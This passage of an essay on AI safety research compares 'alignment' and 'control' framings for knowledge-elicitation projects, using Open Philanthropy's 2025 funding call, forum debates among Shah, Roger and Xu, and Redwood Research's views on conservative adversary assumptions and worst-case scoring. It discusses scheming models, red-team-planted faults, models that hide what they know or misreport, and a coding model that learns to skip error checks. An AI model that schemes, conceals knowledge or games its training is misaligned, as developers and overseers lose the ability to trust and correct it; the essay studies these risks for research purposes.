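Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which offered roughly $40 million over five months, was stricter. (The organisation has since changed its name, according to a note on Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025).) The call had 21 research areas, many with their own eligibility criteria. An elicitation project would have had to look quite different under each of these headings:

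| Heading | What the project had to do | What the funder preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations | Use valuable tasks that offer an opportunity for harm, with a red team that pursues a harmful objective | Not compared here |
| Alignment stress tests: building the faulty model | Give the red team full access to the model's weights, and make the fault hard to detect or remove | Faults that also survive adversarial training, and harm that takes some competence |
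| Alignment stress tests: defending against the fault | Give the red team the same access, so that the defender can't prevent the fault | Detecting the inputs that trigger the fault while the model is in use |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model, without monitors around it | Methods that don't search for inputs on which the model fails |

In the earlier example, one team retrained a misreporting model and another fitted a probe to it. The probe would not qualify under the last heading, because Open Philanthropy wanted models that never try to break the rules and thought it risky to rely too heavily on monitors. It could qualify as a defence in a stress test, where the funder most wanted detection during use.

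The retraining is the clearest case of alignment research, but it is harder to fit into a funding category. Open Philanthropy gave removing a planted fault from a given model lower priority in its stress tests category because it considered the problem too difficult. The team might have had a better chance under the category for alternatives to adversarial training, but only by showing that retraining improved the model's worst-case behaviour, not just that it lowered the average rate of false answers.

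### The dispute over the call's priorities

In the comments on Open Philanthropy's call, Shah regretted how little of it was about alignment. He thought only one area, alternatives to adversarial training, was mainly and directly relevant. Most of the rest was evaluation, or basic science that might be useful later. He thought this work deserved a lot of effort, "just not all of our effort".

Shah wanted more scalable oversight work in which researchers actually train the systems, and more work on methods such as MONA, which rewards a model for steps an overseer approves of rather than for the outcome of the whole task. He admitted that such projects need a lot of computation and nearly the best models available, so they suit large companies better and produce fewer papers per dollar. But he thought universities and non-profits should still try, because they are so much bigger than the companies'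 research teams.

The main reply came from a commenter Shah calls Fabien, apparently the researcher Fabien Roger. Roger tentatively doubted that ordinary work on oversight would change what companies do. He thought companies would probably find and use techniques that make models more useful without help from safety researchers, and would probably ignore other techniques because the evidence that they reduce risk is weak. He did want more people to work on alignment, but on more ambitious ideas.

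He listed three things that would change his mind. The first was a technique that had better safety properties and performed almost as well, but was so hard to get working that companies wouldn't bother with it unless someone had done the early work. The second was a demonstration that leaving out simple precautions leads to very bad results in realistic conditions. The third was progress in making models better at safety research than ordinary training does.

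Shah thought that MONA and debate had some chance of meeting these conditions. Most persuasively, he argued that a company that first tries MONA when problems appear will get poor results, because nobody will have worked out how to give the approvals well. He also gave an example of a benefit that companies might miss, in which a coding model learns to skip error checks because this makes programs faster, and the developers blame the later failures on bad luck. A model trained with MONA would write code that causes fewer bugs, but the developers would learn this only if they tried it. Roger found the example plausible and edited his first comment to say he had been at least somewhat wrong.

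Roger remained keen on testing debate against schemers. He was also interested in using debate to remedy training that rewards subtle cheating of a kind that makes models more dangerous but doesn't show up in benchmarks of feedback quality. When Shah asked, he acknowledged that the call covered the first project but not the second. The second isn't control research in Redwood's sense, since it doesn't assume a scheming model. A company looking at ordinary quality scores would not see the benefit of either project. Roger's preference therefore only partly follows the alignment–control distinction.

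Ordinary knowledge elicitation is open to his criticism. *Defining alignment research* suggests that techniques for eliciting latent knowledge may help AI systems make better use of what they already represent, such as the knowledge about protein folding hidden in AlphaFold's weights. A company would have its own reasons to develop such a technique, or to develop ICM if it can replace paid human labelling. It has less reason to test whether the technique still works on a model that hides what it knows, because its customers will see no difference until the technique fails.

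Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that three projects would each reduce risk by the same amount if companies used the results. The value of funding one then depends on how much the research raises the chance of use:

| Project | Chance of use with the research | Chance of use without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate elicitation, which companies would find anyway | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
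| More accurate elicitation, which companies would try too late and abandon | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Elicitation that works on models that hide what they know | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

The adversarial project is worth five times as much as the ordinary one on Roger's view of companies (first row), and a little over half as much on Shah's (second row). An elicitation experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how companies behave. Assuming equal benefits also biases the comparison towards ordinary elicitation if failures on scheming models would be much more harmful.

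### How to divide the effort

Xu had argued for a shift in the other direction a few months before the call. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, he guessed that researchers should be split roughly evenly between the two fields, and that a reader working on alignment had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. He compared AI companies to a hedge fund worried about employees stealing its data. The fund should choose people who want to stay loyal, but it would be foolish not to make theft difficult as well.

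His practical reason was that control is easier to work on. Researchers can borrow methods from people who protect secrets against insiders, and established security professionals could judge the result. No comparable profession exists to check alignment proposals.

Shah disagreed with the strength of this recommendation, partly because he thinks most research helps both fields. For the same reason, he objected to a view he attributes to Redwood, that a company should put its best team on control and its second-best on alignment. He thinks the division makes sense for choosing which plan a company will carry out, but much less for choosing research. Google DeepMind, where he works, seems to plan for control separately, because his forum page lists a "GDM AI Control Roadmap" alongside a July 2026 summary of the AGI Safety and Alignment team's work.

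### How strong to make the adversary

A project's aim affects the design of its test, starting with the adversary. According to Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, control researchers often assume that the model always opposes the safeguards, knows what they are and plans well, because safeguards that hold against such a model should also hold against a weaker one. The post compares this approach with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

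The post recommends these assumptions for only about half of control research. It doesn't claim that most of the risk comes from such models, and the first dangerous models may well be less competent. The assumptions were appealing partly because regulators could have demanded a simple, strict test, which now looks less likely.

In an alignment test, the adversary's strength depends mostly on how firmly the misreporting is ingrained, since the tester wants to know whether training can remove it. A method that fails only on the most persistent misreporting a red team can train into a model may still be the best one available for the faults developers actually face.

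Control research can lose good methods in the same way. Redwood Research warns that strict evaluations undervalue techniques that depend on the adversary being weaker than assumed, including methods that read a model's internals without a principled account of why they work. Most probes used for elicitation fit this description. Redwood suggests evaluating such methods separately, then using judgement to give them extra weight. This is reasonable, but it brings back some of the discretion that strict tests were supposed to remove.

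### Average or worst-case results

According to the post on Redwood Research's blog, a control evaluation is meant to put an upper bound on the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the model is scheming. So the tester reports the result against the best attack the red team could find. An alignment project may reasonably report an average as well, if the developer wants to know which training method usually produces the most truthful model.

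The two scores can favour different methods. Suppose elicitor A gets the truth from an ordinary model 95% of the time and from the red team's best adversary 40% of the time, while elicitor B manages 88% and 75%. If p is the probability that the real model is like that adversary, A is better on average when

7 × (1 − p) > 35 × p

which means when p is below one in six. A developer who thinks p is 5% would choose A for everyday work. For a claim that has to hold even if the model is adversarial, the same developer should choose B, whatever the value of p. A funder who compares the two projects by a single published score will get whichever answer the applicants' choice of score favours.

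Worst-case scores also have a practical drawback, as they can overstate what an adversary is able to do. Redwood Research describes a study in which finding the adversary's best strategy took a complicated optimisation program running on specialised chips. It was absurd to assume that the model could do this in its head, but any weaker assumption would have been more arbitrary. A red team testing an elicitor would also have to choose between an unrealistic assumption and a more arbitrary one.

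### Models beyond human ability, and when to stop

An elicitation method for alignment eventually has to work on models that know far more than people do. AISI points to one obstacle to doing this with consistency training. On short problems, it is clear which other statements an answer has to agree with, but in general the model has to find the relevant questions itself. Nobody knows whether consistency over a fixed number of them guarantees consistency overall. A method could therefore do well on every current benchmark and still not be ready for use on those models.

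Control research can have a nearer time limit. In the thread on Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a commenter who is evidently a colleague of Shlegeris's writes that control stops working once AI systems are capable enough. He expects it to be breaking down by the time models are slightly smarter than any human, unless control proves easy or developers do it very well. The hope is to use controlled models before then for research that makes their successors trustworthy.

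Another commenter objects that the hard parts of alignment are confusing and difficult to verify, so people couldn't trust a misaligned model's advice on them. The first commenter replies that much useful alignment work isn't like this, and that checking the rest may be easier than the objection supposes. The exchange shows why an elicitor could be valuable even if it failed on models smarter than top human scientists. If it reliably got honest research advice from models at that level, it would serve the control plan's purpose. An alignment researcher who wanted a method that keeps working on smarter models would consider it unfinished.

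Control and alignment projects have different stopping points. A control project can finish with one model in one use once the measured risk is low enough, then start again with the next model. An alignment project has to show that the training will also produce truthful answers to questions outside the test, and it has no natural last test. Xu offers a way to make the alignment target more definite, by asking both how aligned the models are and how aligned they need to be for the job. A training method that leaves 2% of answers false might be good enough for a job where safeguards make an occasional lie harmless, but it would need more work for a model without safeguards.

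### Replacing the label with an assumption and a claim

These choices depend on what a test assumes and what it is supposed to establish, so readers would learn more if a team stated both instead of labeling its work "alignment" or "control". For example, the team might write that its model misreports before training, and claim that after training the model misreports less than 2% of the time on new questions.

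The field's vocabulary gives this view some support. Redwood Research regrets having used "control" both for the general aim of reducing harm from scheming models and for a particular kind of evaluation with strict assumptions. It suggests calling the second "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations", an ugly name that includes some of the assumptions. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's call, Shah proposed dropping the term "scalable oversight" because people use it in conflicting ways.

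Labels are still useful for looking at many projects at once. Shah needed the category "alignment research" to complain that the call contained little of it. *Defining alignment research* observes that researchers disagree about which research is helpful because they disagree about which threats are likely. A funder who is unsure about the threats may want to split money between training models to be honest and preparing for models that aren't. To do that, the funder needs to know roughly how much goes to each.

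A second difficulty is that applicants could choose convenient assumptions, such as an adversary that their elicitor already beats. The label "control evaluation" at least creates an expectation that the red team tried hard. Redwood Research argues that when developers may rely on an adversary's supposed weaknesses, they can more easily make flawed safety arguments, sometimes by accident, because a few of many weak experiments will look reassuring by chance. Funders would have to ask, before seeing the results, how the team chose its adversary and what would count as failure.

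This seems an acceptable drawback for individual projects, while the labels remain useful for dividing a budget. AISI's entry on malign initialisations is already close to a good proposal. It includes both an assumption about the model and a quantity to measure, and a team could run that experiment without first agreeing which field it belongs to.
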